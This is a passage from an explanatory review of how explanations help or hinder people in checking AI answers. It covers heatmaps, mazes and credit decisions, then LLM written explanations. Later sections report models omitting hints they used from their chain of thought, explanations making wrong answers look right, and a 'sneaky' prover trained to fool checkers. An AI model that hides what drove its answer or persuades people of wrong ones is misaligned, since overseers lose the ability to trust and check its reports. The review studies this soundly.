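As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. They classify 24 as tasks where the explanation did not let people verify the answer. In 21 of these, the person and the AI together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. In the other 3 they did, but they also did when people saw only the AI's advice and its confidence. In the remaining 5 tasks, the explanation let people verify the answer, and the person and the AI together outperformed either alone.

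Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the studies had appeared, so knowing the results could have influenced their judgment. Four of the five successes came from question-answering tasks, so the type of task may explain part of the benefit. A stronger test would keep the task the same and change only how hard the answer is to check.

### Making the check cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, did this with mazes in five experiments with 731 people. They started from the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a right answer, and accept the AI's advice unchecked when checking doesn't seem worthwhile.

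Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, the path it gave as an explanation went through a wall. The main measure was overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

| What the researchers varied | Participants | Result |
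|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | 340 | The path reduced overreliance in large mazes, with no clear effect in small and medium ones |
| Highlighted path or the same path in words | 340 (170 from the first experiment) | Less overreliance with the highlighted path in medium and large mazes |
| A path that stops or turns blue at a wall | 286 (31 new) | No overreliance at all with the blue path |
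| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| Pay that people would give up for a path | 76 | They gave up more in harder mazes, and more for highlighted than for written paths |

The mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. In the smallest, people could find the exit almost as quickly as they could follow a highlighted path, so the theory predicts little benefit from an explanation. The results fit this prediction but do not establish it, because the estimate for small mazes was very imprecise. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted a benefit for medium mazes, and the estimate was in that direction, but its 95% credible interval included zero. In large mazes the benefit was clear, and it appeared again in the bonus experiment. People were also more accurate overall in large mazes when the path was highlighted, so they were not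 simply rejecting more of the AI's advice.

The written paths ("left, up, right") are perhaps the most useful comparison for designers. They give the same route as the highlighted path, but the reader has to transfer each word to the maze. Overreliance did not differ between written paths and no explanation. One weakness is that Vasconcelos and colleagues did not assign people to these two groups at random. They later recruited the people who saw written paths and compared them with participants from the first experiment.

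With the blue path, the 15 participants each saw 3 wrong suggestions and accepted none of them. Even if people accepted 6% of wrong suggestions in the long run, a sample of 45 decisions would contain no acceptances about one time in 16. In practice, a program that can colour the path blue where it crosses a wall has already detected the error and could reject the answer without asking anyone, but nobody has an equivalent detector for a wrong tumour grade.

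As the bonus experiment shows, participants may have little reason to check the AI's answer. When the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking can raise the expected bonus by at most 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. Many people would not search a large maze for 0.2 cents. Some of the overreliance found in studies that paid a flat fee may therefore reflect the pay.

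In the last experiment, participants chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with the suggestion and a path as an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower amount after each choice to find the point where participants were indifferent. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. They valued explanations more in the conditions where explanations had reduced overreliance, although 19 credits were worth only about 2 cents.

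A maze solution is unusually easy to check because everyone knows the rules and the path contains all the information needed. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that highlighted patches in ordinary image classification give incomplete information about the model, and that their theory still needs testing in that setting. They also mention a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked for clinical validation of the tool instead.

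### The verifiability score

A surgeon has no path to follow on a scan, but heatmaps could still help if plausible ones tended to accompany right grades and implausible ones wrong grades. In their 2022 paper, Jin and colleagues propose the verifiability score to measure this tendency without a user study:

V = ρ(p, q).

Here p lists the plausibility of the explanation for each test case, q lists the quality of the model's decision in the same cases, and ρ is a correlation. Jin and colleagues measure q as the probability the network assigns to the correct grade, so the calculation requires cases with confirmed grades. They use Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks:

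ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a case's two ranks and n is the number of cases. The formula applies when no two cases tie.

Suppose two algorithms explain the same network's grades for five scans:

| Scan | Quality q (rank) | Plausibility, algorithm A (rank) | Plausibility, algorithm B (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 (1) | 0.9 (1) | 0.90 (5) |
| 2 | 0.6 (3) | 0.7 (2) | 0.91 (4) |
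| 3 | 0.8 (2) | 0.6 (3) | 0.92 (3) |
| 4 | 0.4 (5) | 0.3 (4) | 0.93 (2) |
| 5 | 0.5 (4) | 0.2 (5) | 0.94 (1) |

For algorithm A, the squared differences add up to 4, so V = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For algorithm B, they add up to 36, so V = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8. Algorithm B has the higher average plausibility (0.92 against 0.54), but its heatmaps are most plausible on the two scans where the network performs worst. A surgeon who trusts plausible heatmaps would therefore be better off with algorithm A.

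Because Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, V doesn't reflect whether the differences in plausibility are large enough for anyone to see. If algorithm B's five plausibility values were in the same order as the network's quality, V would be 1, even though no surgeon would notice the difference between 0.90 and 0.94. Developers should therefore report how much plausibility varies as well as V.

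V can also be high when the explanations fail to expose errors. Take five scans with q = 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and p = 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. With only two possible grades, the network is wrong only on the last scan. The heatmap for that scan looks more plausible than two of the heatmaps for correct grades, but V is still 0.7 because plausibility rises with the network's certainty across the four correct scans. This may explain how V could be positive for brain scans even though Jin and colleagues found no significant difference in plausibility between correct and incorrect predictions. Calculating V separately for right and wrong answers, or comparing their average plausibility, would reveal the problem.

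### Sixteen algorithms and 35 neurosurgeons

Jin and colleagues calculated V for 16 heatmap algorithms on brain tumour scans, again measuring plausibility by overlap with the tumour's outline. They repeated the test on five networks that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

| Algorithm | V (mean ± standard deviation over five networks) |
|---|---|
| Feature Ablation | 0.52 ± 0.06 |
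| Occlusion | 0.52 ± 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 ± 0.08 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.30 ± 0.15 |
| LIME | 0.28 ± 0.10 |
| GradCAM | 0.13 ± 0.15 |

Jin and colleagues consider even the best of these inadequate for verifying decisions. A correlation of 0.52 means the ranking by plausibility accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the ranking by quality. The order near the top is also uncertain, since the leading algorithms differ by less than the spread between networks. GradCAM came last, although it clearly helped people predict a model's answers about huskies and wolves in the experiments by Colin and colleagues. The two studies used different images and networks, so the comparison only weakly suggests that an algorithm can be good at showing what a model uses but poor at showing when the model is wrong.

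The score is only relevant if people judge the AI's answer by the plausibility of its explanation. Jin and colleagues tested this assumption with the ratings from the 35 neurosurgeons mentioned earlier. The ratings averaged 6.45 out of 10 when the surgeon agreed with the AI and 3.82 when the surgeon disagreed, but they overlapped a good deal. When surgeons agreed, a quarter of the ratings were 5 or lower, and when they disagreed, a quarter were 5.5 or higher.

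The main difficulty is still the direction of cause and effect, since agreeing with a grade may lead surgeons to rate its heatmap as more plausible. Researchers could test this by showing surgeons the same scan and suggested grade but choosing each surgeon's heatmap at random. If surgeons shown a more plausible heatmap accepted the grade more often, plausibility would be influencing their decisions.

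The statistical test also treated the surgeons' judgments as independent, although each surgeon made about 21 of the 744 decisions compared. If one surgeon's ratings had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the 744 decisions would be equivalent to roughly 250 independent ones. The reported t-value of 9.24 would then fall to about 5.3, which is still strong evidence of a difference. Dependence between judgments therefore makes the reported p-value too small, but it probably does not explain the result.

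Agreement is also a poor measure of good judgment. The 95 disagreements may include cases where the surgeon caught an error and others where they rejected a correct grade, and the comparison of ratings does not separate the two.

### A confidence value as the baseline

The network's displayed confidence might be as useful to the surgeon as a heatmap. With two possible grades, this confidence is the larger of q and 1 − q. In the first example, it is 0.95, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 for the five scans. The rank correlation of these values with q is 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.8 for algorithm A's heatmaps. Jin and colleagues don't report this baseline for the 16 algorithms, so we can't tell from their results whether any of the heatmaps would add useful information to the displayed confidence.

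Confidence is close to q by construction. The two are identical when the network is right but differ sharply when it is confidently wrong. If it assigns 95% to the wrong grade, the screen shows 95% while q is only 0.05. A heatmap could be valuable in these cases if it looked odd. A more informative test would therefore select the scans on which the network is very confident and check whether implausible heatmaps identify the errors among them.

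### Errors caught, false alarms and time

Whatever V an algorithm achieves, researchers eventually have to observe people making decisions. Three measures describe how well they check the AI's answers:

- the share of the AI's wrong answers that they reject (errors caught)
- the share of its right answers that they reject (false alarms)
- the time each check takes

Researchers need both the share of errors caught and the share of false alarms, because a surgeon who rejected every grade would catch every error but also reject every correct grade. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the share of errors caught exceeded the share of false alarms by 41 percentage points with similar photographs (63% against 22%) and by 29 with ingredient lists (48% against 19%). The photographs therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones and did not just make them more suspicious in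 general.

Time can change which display is preferable. Suppose surgeons check 100 suggested grades, of which 10 are wrong, and ask for a ten-minute second opinion whenever they reject one. The results might look like this:

| | Heatmap | Confidence value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong grades rejected (of 10) | 7 | 6 |
| Right grades rejected (of 90) | 18 | 9 |
| Time per check | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
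| Total time with second opinions | 300 minutes | 158 minutes |

In this invented example, the heatmap helps catch one more error but adds 142 minutes. The extra time could be worthwhile if the error would have led to the wrong operation, but not if a later test would have revealed it anyway. The heatmap would look worse in a study that counted only correct decisions about whether to accept the AI's grade (79 against 87), but better in one that counted only errors caught.

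People can also reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. With two grades, rejecting one leaves the other, but with four, a surgeon can recognise that grade 2 is wrong and still choose grade 3 for a grade 4 tumour. Studies with more than two possible answers should report both how often people reject wrong answers and how often they choose the right one.

### When an explanation contradicts common sense

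People sometimes reject an AI's answer because the explanation contradicts something they know. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines how much such a contradiction proves about the decision itself. The paper focuses on people who want to contest a decision, such as someone refused a loan, but its reasoning also applies to a doctor checking an AI's suggestion.

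In one of their examples, a decision tree trained on a public dataset of German credit applicants rejected an application for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved it for 1,382. LIME likewise gave loan size a positive weight, meaning that asking for more money improved the applicant's chances. Most people would expect the opposite and might conclude that the rejection was a mistake.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this conclusion does not follow, even if the person's expectation is correct. They call a decision correct, given the information about the applicant, when it matches what the bank would decide if it knew the true probability of repayment. The model only estimates that probability.

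Suppose the bank approves anyone whose probability of repayment is above 0.5, and a single feature x happens to equal that probability. A badly trained model estimates 2x for values of x below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest, so it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. With numbers close to those in the paper, two similar applicants would fare as follows:

| | x | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
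|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Similar person | 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |

A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant that a nearly identical person would get the loan. The applicant is right that two such similar people should receive the same decision, so one of the decisions must be wrong. But the wrong decision is the other person's approval, and correcting it would not help the applicant.

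LIME can reveal even less. At x = 0.6, the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true probability rises. LIME would therefore report a negative weight, which contradicts common sense, and the model is indeed wrong about the direction. But the model correctly approves everyone near 0.6, so none of these decisions has to change. The contradiction shows only that some of the model's probability estimates in this area are wrong.

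The paper makes a similar but weaker argument about Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision for similar cases. In the counterexample, the person knows that the bank should refuse everyone below 0.5, but this rule does not cover the applicant, who is at 0.55. If a correct rule did cover the applicant and the model's decision went against it, the decision would be wrong. The claim that such conflicts show at most an error somewhere nearby is therefore too strong for rules of this kind. Still, the rule and the decision would be enough to prove the error without the explanation.

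An explanation that contradicts common sense can be useful evidence that a decision is wrong, even if it doesn't prove it. Suppose 10% of refusals are wrong, and that explanations contradict common sense for 60% of the wrong refusals and 20% of the right ones. Among 1,000 refusals, 60 wrong ones and 180 right ones would have contradictory explanations, so a refusal with such an explanation would have a 25% chance of being wrong. That would be a good reason to review the refusal, but not to reverse it automatically. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a contradiction can be a starting point, though they call it a very weak signal because most models make errors somewhere. They did not measure how weak it is, which would require counting errors caught and false alarms, as in a study with surgeons.

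The paper supports a narrower claim than "explanations cannot reveal errors". Of the common methods that assign weights to features, it analyses only LIME in detail and discusses Shapley values briefly. Its theorems were not designed for a surgeon judging whether a heatmap covers the right tissue. The credit example also comes from an unusually poor model, which was right for 68% of the test applicants, while approving everyone would have been right for about 70%.

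Freiesleben and colleagues recommend evidence that bears directly on the decision. The most straightforward kind is a mistake in the data, such as the wrong income, whose correction would change the model's decision. Another is information the model never had. For example, a student whose essay a program flags for cheating could show earlier drafts.

They also suggest training many equally good models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used at the start, and telling the applicant how much the models disagree. If 30 out of 100 such models would approve the loan and 70 would refuse it, at least 30 must be wrong, whichever decision is correct. The split shows that the outcome depended partly on chance. It does not mean that a refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because the 70 models that refuse could all be right.

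A surgeon could check a suggested grade with the same kinds of evidence. The scan might belong to another patient, equally accurate networks might give a different grade, or the patient's history might contain something the network was never given. Confirming the name on the scan takes a few seconds and requires no explanation of the network.

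## Checking answers that a language model explains in words

The neurosurgeon who called the colour maps useless without text wanted an AI to give its reasons in sentences, as a radiologist does. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge collections of text to generate text, can do this for almost any answer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT usually add supporting facts to a factual answer and a derivation to a mathematical one, even if nobody asks for them.

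*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that a language model asked to explain an incorrect answer can make that answer look correct, both to people and to other language models acting as judges. Unlike a heatmap, which can only highlight parts of the scan in front of the surgeon, a written explanation can also contain invented facts.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an explanation of why an answer is correct from an explanation of how the model arrived at it. Chatbots give the first kind, and the reasons they offer may have played no part in producing the answer. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, nine took its responses as at least partly faithful accounts of how the system reached its answers, especially if the responses listed steps or cited sources.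 Three others, who all knew a lot about LLMs, firmly rejected that view.

Someone checking a single answer may need only reasons why it is correct. If a chatbot supports its answer with a population figure, the reader can look the figure up without knowing how the model produced the answer. The benefit depends on whether people check.

### Explanations, passages and arguments on both sides

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to each judge whether 20 claims were true, half of which were. One claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The claims came from a dataset whose contributors had used Wikipedia to write statements that would fool other people.

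The participants were divided into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other groups also saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia by a search program, a ChatGPT explanation, both of these, or a pair of ChatGPT explanations arguing for and against the claim. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, and received the same ten paragraphs. When asked for a single explanation, it gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

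| What people saw with the claim | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people judged about 74% of claims correctly with ChatGPT's explanation and 73% with the paragraphs, compared with 59% when they saw only the claims. They took 1 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the paragraphs, so the explanation would have looked better in a study that reported only average accuracy and time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people did worse with its explanation than with no help. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they seldom noticed a reason to be careful.

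The two-sided explanations don't give a verdict, so people have to compare the arguments. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated the false ranking, and its argument against gave the correct one, fifth. A reader who knows nothing about baseball can only judge which text sounds better. Comparing the strength of the two arguments was the most common way participants decided (42% of the reasons they gave). In another 27%, they adopted an answer because both texts supported it, although the researchers had asked for texts supporting opposite answers. A more capable model may be better at arguing for the wrong side, in which case the two texts would agree less often.

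Two-sided explanations helped when ChatGPT was wrong and hurt when it was right, so their value depends on how often it is wrong. If q is the share of wrong verdicts, the two kinds of explanation lead to equal accuracy when

0.87(1 − q) + 0.35q = 0.73(1 − q) + 0.56q,

which gives q = 0.40. By the same calculation, the Wikipedia paragraphs overtake the single explanation at an error rate of about 30%. If people behaved the same way with a model that was wrong only 5% of the time, the single explanation would lead to higher average accuracy than either the paragraphs alone or the two-sided explanations, but people would still accept most of the remaining errors. For a question with serious consequences, the average may therefore be the wrong basis for choosing a display.

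People who saw both the paragraphs and the explanation were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only one of them, and they took the longest, at 2.7 minutes per claim. But with 16 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, such as the rise in accuracy from 35% to 43% when ChatGPT was wrong.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with the help of a fictional AI called Theta, which was right on half of them. Theta's response could include an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The researchers generated the explanations with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

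| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% |
| With explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People who saw only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, and the wrong answer to these often seemed more likely. So the differences between the rows are more informative than the absolute numbers.

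Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71% wanted to ask one after seeing the answer alone, compared with 28% after also seeing an explanation.

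However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that poor or invented sources might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

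Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, and with only three such questions, other differences between the questions could explain the gap. But in the study by Si and colleagues, the most common reason participants correctly rejected ChatGPT's verdict was also that its explanation contradicted itself (41%).

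Kim and colleagues suggest automatically detecting and highlighting contradictions. This seems worthwhile, because people still accepted most of the answers whose explanations refuted them. This would not help with explanations that are consistent but wrong, which may make up a larger share of errors as models improve.

### Written explanations of chest X-rays

The participants in both experiments knew little about the questions. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested written explanations on 85 doctors and medical students who were trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was present. The AI gave no explanation for 20 of the X-rays, a heatmap for 20, a written explanation for 20, and both for the other 20.

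The AI was right in 70% of cases. Its written explanations came from a model trained on sentences from radiology reports, and its heatmaps came from GradCAM. Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the suggested finding was correct. An explanation can be mostly accurate and still support a wrong diagnosis. For example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung in one case, but the radiologists rated its explanation highly.

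Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with the written explanation than with the heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. The written explanation was especially harmful when it was relatively accurate but the AI's suggestion was wrong, because participants then accepted the suggestion about 10 points more often than they did without any explanation.

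The combination of text and heatmap did best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the suggestion, meaning a relatively accurate explanation of a right answer or an inaccurate one of a wrong answer. Accuracy in these cases was 6.3 points higher than without an explanation. But doctors cannot know in advance which cases these are, and the benefit disappeared when Kayser and colleagues included the others. Participants also took longer with the combination, at 43 seconds per X-ray compared with 36 without an explanation. The main reason to use it is therefore that adding a heatmap may reduce how many errors doctors accept if a hospital is going to show written explanations anyway.

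On average, participants preferred the written explanations and ranked the heatmaps last. They estimated that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, although both used the same classifier. As in the meal experiments, people preferred an explanation with which they caught fewer errors.

### Shape puzzles and law school questions

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used newer language models in three experiments. In the first, 27 people solved up to 16 puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing. They picked the missing panel from a set of options, then saw the AI's choice and could change their answer. Next they saw an explanation, either a heatmap or text written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and could change their answer again.

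Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's choice, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence on a five-point scale hardly changed when they saw the AI's choice (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. Because everyone went through all three stages on the same puzzles, this is fairly good evidence that explanations can raise confidence without improving answers. However, the figures combine text and heatmap explanations, so they don't show how much of the effect came from the fluent text.

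In the second experiment, 100 people in five groups of 20 solved ten of these puzzles with different kinds of help. In the third, 80 people in four groups of 20 answered ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with answers from ChatGPT-5. The AI was right on six of the ten questions in both experiments. Cohen and colleagues measured error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the correct one.

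| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Error recovery | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape puzzles | LLM explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Shape puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | LLM explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
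| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the shape puzzles, people recovered from more than twice as many errors when they saw probabilities as when they saw explanations. The first version of the paper presented this as evidence that fluent explanations hide errors, and reported a significant difference in recovery across conditions (p < 0.001). The revised version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, reports the same two recovery rates but gives a p-value of 0.055.

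The first analysis had at least two weaknesses. It treated a decision rule as a sixth group of participants. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its two most probable options were more than 10 points apart and otherwise used the participant's answer. Because the rule reused the answers of the 20 people who saw probabilities, it was not a separate group, and the revision leaves it out of the statistical comparisons. The first version also gave the same test statistic, 50.55, for both recovery and accuracy, so one of them was probably a copying mistake.

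A p-value of 0.055 means that if the displays made no difference, chance would produce differences at least this large about one time in 18. This is weak evidence that the displays made a difference, and it does not show that they made none. The test also compares all the conditions at once, so it does not establish that probabilities are better than explanations. The two recovery rates are 13 of 80 decisions and 30 of 80.

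A larger study of the same design would not show whether explanations hide errors, because the two groups solved different puzzles with different AIs. The explanation group saw answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the probability group saw answers from DCNet, an image network. To keep both AIs at 60% accuracy, Cohen and colleagues selected ten puzzles for each display. If DCNet's errors were easier to correct, people would have corrected more of them with any display. The probabilities also showed which option came second, which may have helped people find the right answer after rejecting the wrong one. The result is consistent with explanations hiding errors, but to test whether they do, researchers would have to show the same wrong answers to the same puzzles with each display.

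On the LSAT, by contrast, people who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, more often than the AI (60%) and significantly more often than any other group. The evidence on recovery is less certain, because the paper again gives the same statistic (22.30) for recovery and accuracy.

Cohen and colleagues think the explanations worked better here because LSAT questions are already in words, whereas readers had to translate descriptions of the puzzles into shapes. This fits the maze experiments, in which a highlighted path reduced overreliance more than the same path described in words. Another possible reason is that the researchers prompted ChatGPT-5 to write a sentence or two about every LSAT answer choice, so people could read something about the right answer even when the AI had picked a different one. These explanations resembled the two-sided ones that Si and colleagues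 tested, but they also included a verdict. The model, the task and possibly the format all changed between the two experiments, so it is unclear which of these changes mattered.

Displaying probabilities did not help on the LSAT. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to state its confidence in each choice, and it often gave its chosen answer a very high value whether or not the answer was correct. A displayed probability is only useful if it is lower when the AI is wrong. DCNet's probabilities came from its internal scores and tracked its accuracy more closely.

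The first version also concludes that trust and confidence are poor guides to performance. The rise in confidence in the first experiment supports this, but the trust ratings in the other two do not, because on both tasks the kind of help people trusted most also led to the highest accuracy among the kinds they rated.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of persuasiveness, because people who saw an explanation also received extra information. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which a language model writes neutral, somewhat persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations of its predictions. The researchers expected people to follow the AI more often and decide less accurately as the explanations became more persuasive.

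### Predicting a model from its explanations

People who use the same model repeatedly may also want to know whether its explanation of one answer helps them predict its other answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. In their example, GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, is hard to find in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

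To measure the property, researchers take an explanation and generate related questions, then keep the set C of questions whose answers a reader can infer from the explanation. If h(x) is the answer the reader infers for question x and f(x) is the model's actual answer, then

precision = share of questions x in C for which h(x) = f(x)

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions in C.

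Suppose a model generates ten related questions, the explanation implies an answer to six of them, and the model gives the implied answer to five of those six. The precision is 5/6, or 83%. Generality is higher if the six questions cover different subjects than if they all concern pork dishes in Casablanca. Researchers need both measures because an explanation can be precise but reveal little about the model's behaviour on other subjects.

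Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Language models generated the related questions, and people who had passed a qualifying test inferred the answers. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for random guessing. To check that the measure could detect a misleading explanation, the researchers also made the models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

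Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations (a rank correlation of 0.02). Noise in the plausibility ratings cannot fully explain this, because different people's ratings had a correlation of 0.38. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make the models more predictable. These models are now old, but researchers can apply the same test to newer ones.

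One weakness of precision is that it counts answers people could have predicted without the explanation. Most people would guess, for example, that a model will answer "yes" when asked whether Paris is in France. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore measures improvement over the predictions people make without the explanation, as Hase and Bansal did. As in any prediction task, a good result would not show that the model's answers are correct.

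### Chain of thought as an explanation

Many newer models generate a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, explanations written before the answer were not clearly more precise than those written afterwards, even though text that comes first can influence the answer and so seems more likely to show how the model reached it.

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is faithful in several ways. They can cut it short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably did not depend on that part of the text. They can also ask two questions whose answers cannot both be "yes" and see whether the model produces an argument for "yes" each time. A third method is to add a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the hint changes the answer but the chain of thought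 doesn't mention it, the chain of thought has left out something that influenced the answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gave reasoning models hints and found that the models often failed to mention the hints they had used. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to produce long chains of thought are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a similar result for three such models, although that comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of questions.

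Such an omission can matter even if every sentence in the text is true. Suppose a hospital's AI receives a brain scan with a referral letter that mentions a suspected grade 4 tumour. The AI copies the grade from the letter, but its chain of thought describes only the tumour's bright rim and dead core. The surgeon finds both features on the scan and mistakes the AI's answer for an independent second opinion.

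*Lie to Me* also discusses monitorability, which is whether a person reading the chain of thought can detect the factors that matter. A chain of thought can appear faithful but be hard to monitor because it leaves out an important factor. Monitorability varies sharply between model families, so a good result for one developer's model is weak evidence about another's. This matters to a surgeon checking one answer and to people supervising AI systems that act on their own.

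### Training models to write solutions that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied legibility, or how easily a person can check a written solution, and set aside how the model reached its answer. They measured legibility by how accurately people with limited time could judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. This approach fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations are useful when they make an answer easier to verify.

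The researchers, who were at OpenAI, found that rewarding a model only for correct final answers made its solutions harder for people to evaluate. They proposed a training method that involves a small model, the verifier, and a larger one, the prover. The method repeats two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions that the prover wrote in earlier rounds.
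2. The prover learns to write solutions that the verifier accepts. Its instructions tell it to be either "helpful", which means writing correct solutions, or "sneaky", which means writing incorrect ones.

The reward for the prover depends on the verifier's score v, between 0 and 1, and on whether the solution fits the assigned role (q = 1 if it does and 0 if not). Any solution that fits the role must earn more than any solution that does not, and among those that fit, a more convincing one must earn more. One simple formula that meets both conditions is

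r = q(1 + v).

With this formula, a helpful prover receives a reward of 1.9 for a correct solution that the verifier scores at 0.9, but only 1.3 for a correct solution that is hard to follow and scores 0.3. It receives nothing for a wrong solution, however convincing. The sneaky prover receives 1.9 for a wrong solution that scores 0.9. Its attempts expose the verifier's weaknesses, and the verifier learns from them in the next round. A helpful prover therefore cannot rely for long on features that also make wrong solutions convincing.

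As training progressed, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The improvement is encouraging because no human took part in the training, so making solutions easier for a small model to check also made them easier for people to check. However, the same procedure also produced a model that got better at writing wrong solutions that people accept, which is a reason for caution.

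The helpful prover's solutions were more legible, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss a "legibility tax". If a program can check the final answer, as it can for many school problems, there may be little reason to accept a less accurate model. But if a person has to catch the errors, the more legible model could still lead to fewer wrong decisions, even though it is somewhat less accurate.

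The method needs training problems with known answers, and the experiment covered only school mathematics, where a good solution contains everything the reader needs to check it. A surgeon given a written explanation of a brain scan still has to read the scan to check the explanation, as with a heatmap.

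## Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Surgeons rely on an AI appropriately when they accept its right suggestions and reject its wrong ones. An explanation that makes them accept more of both has only made them more willing to follow the AI, so researchers need measures that separate this willingness from the ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

### Trust and reliance

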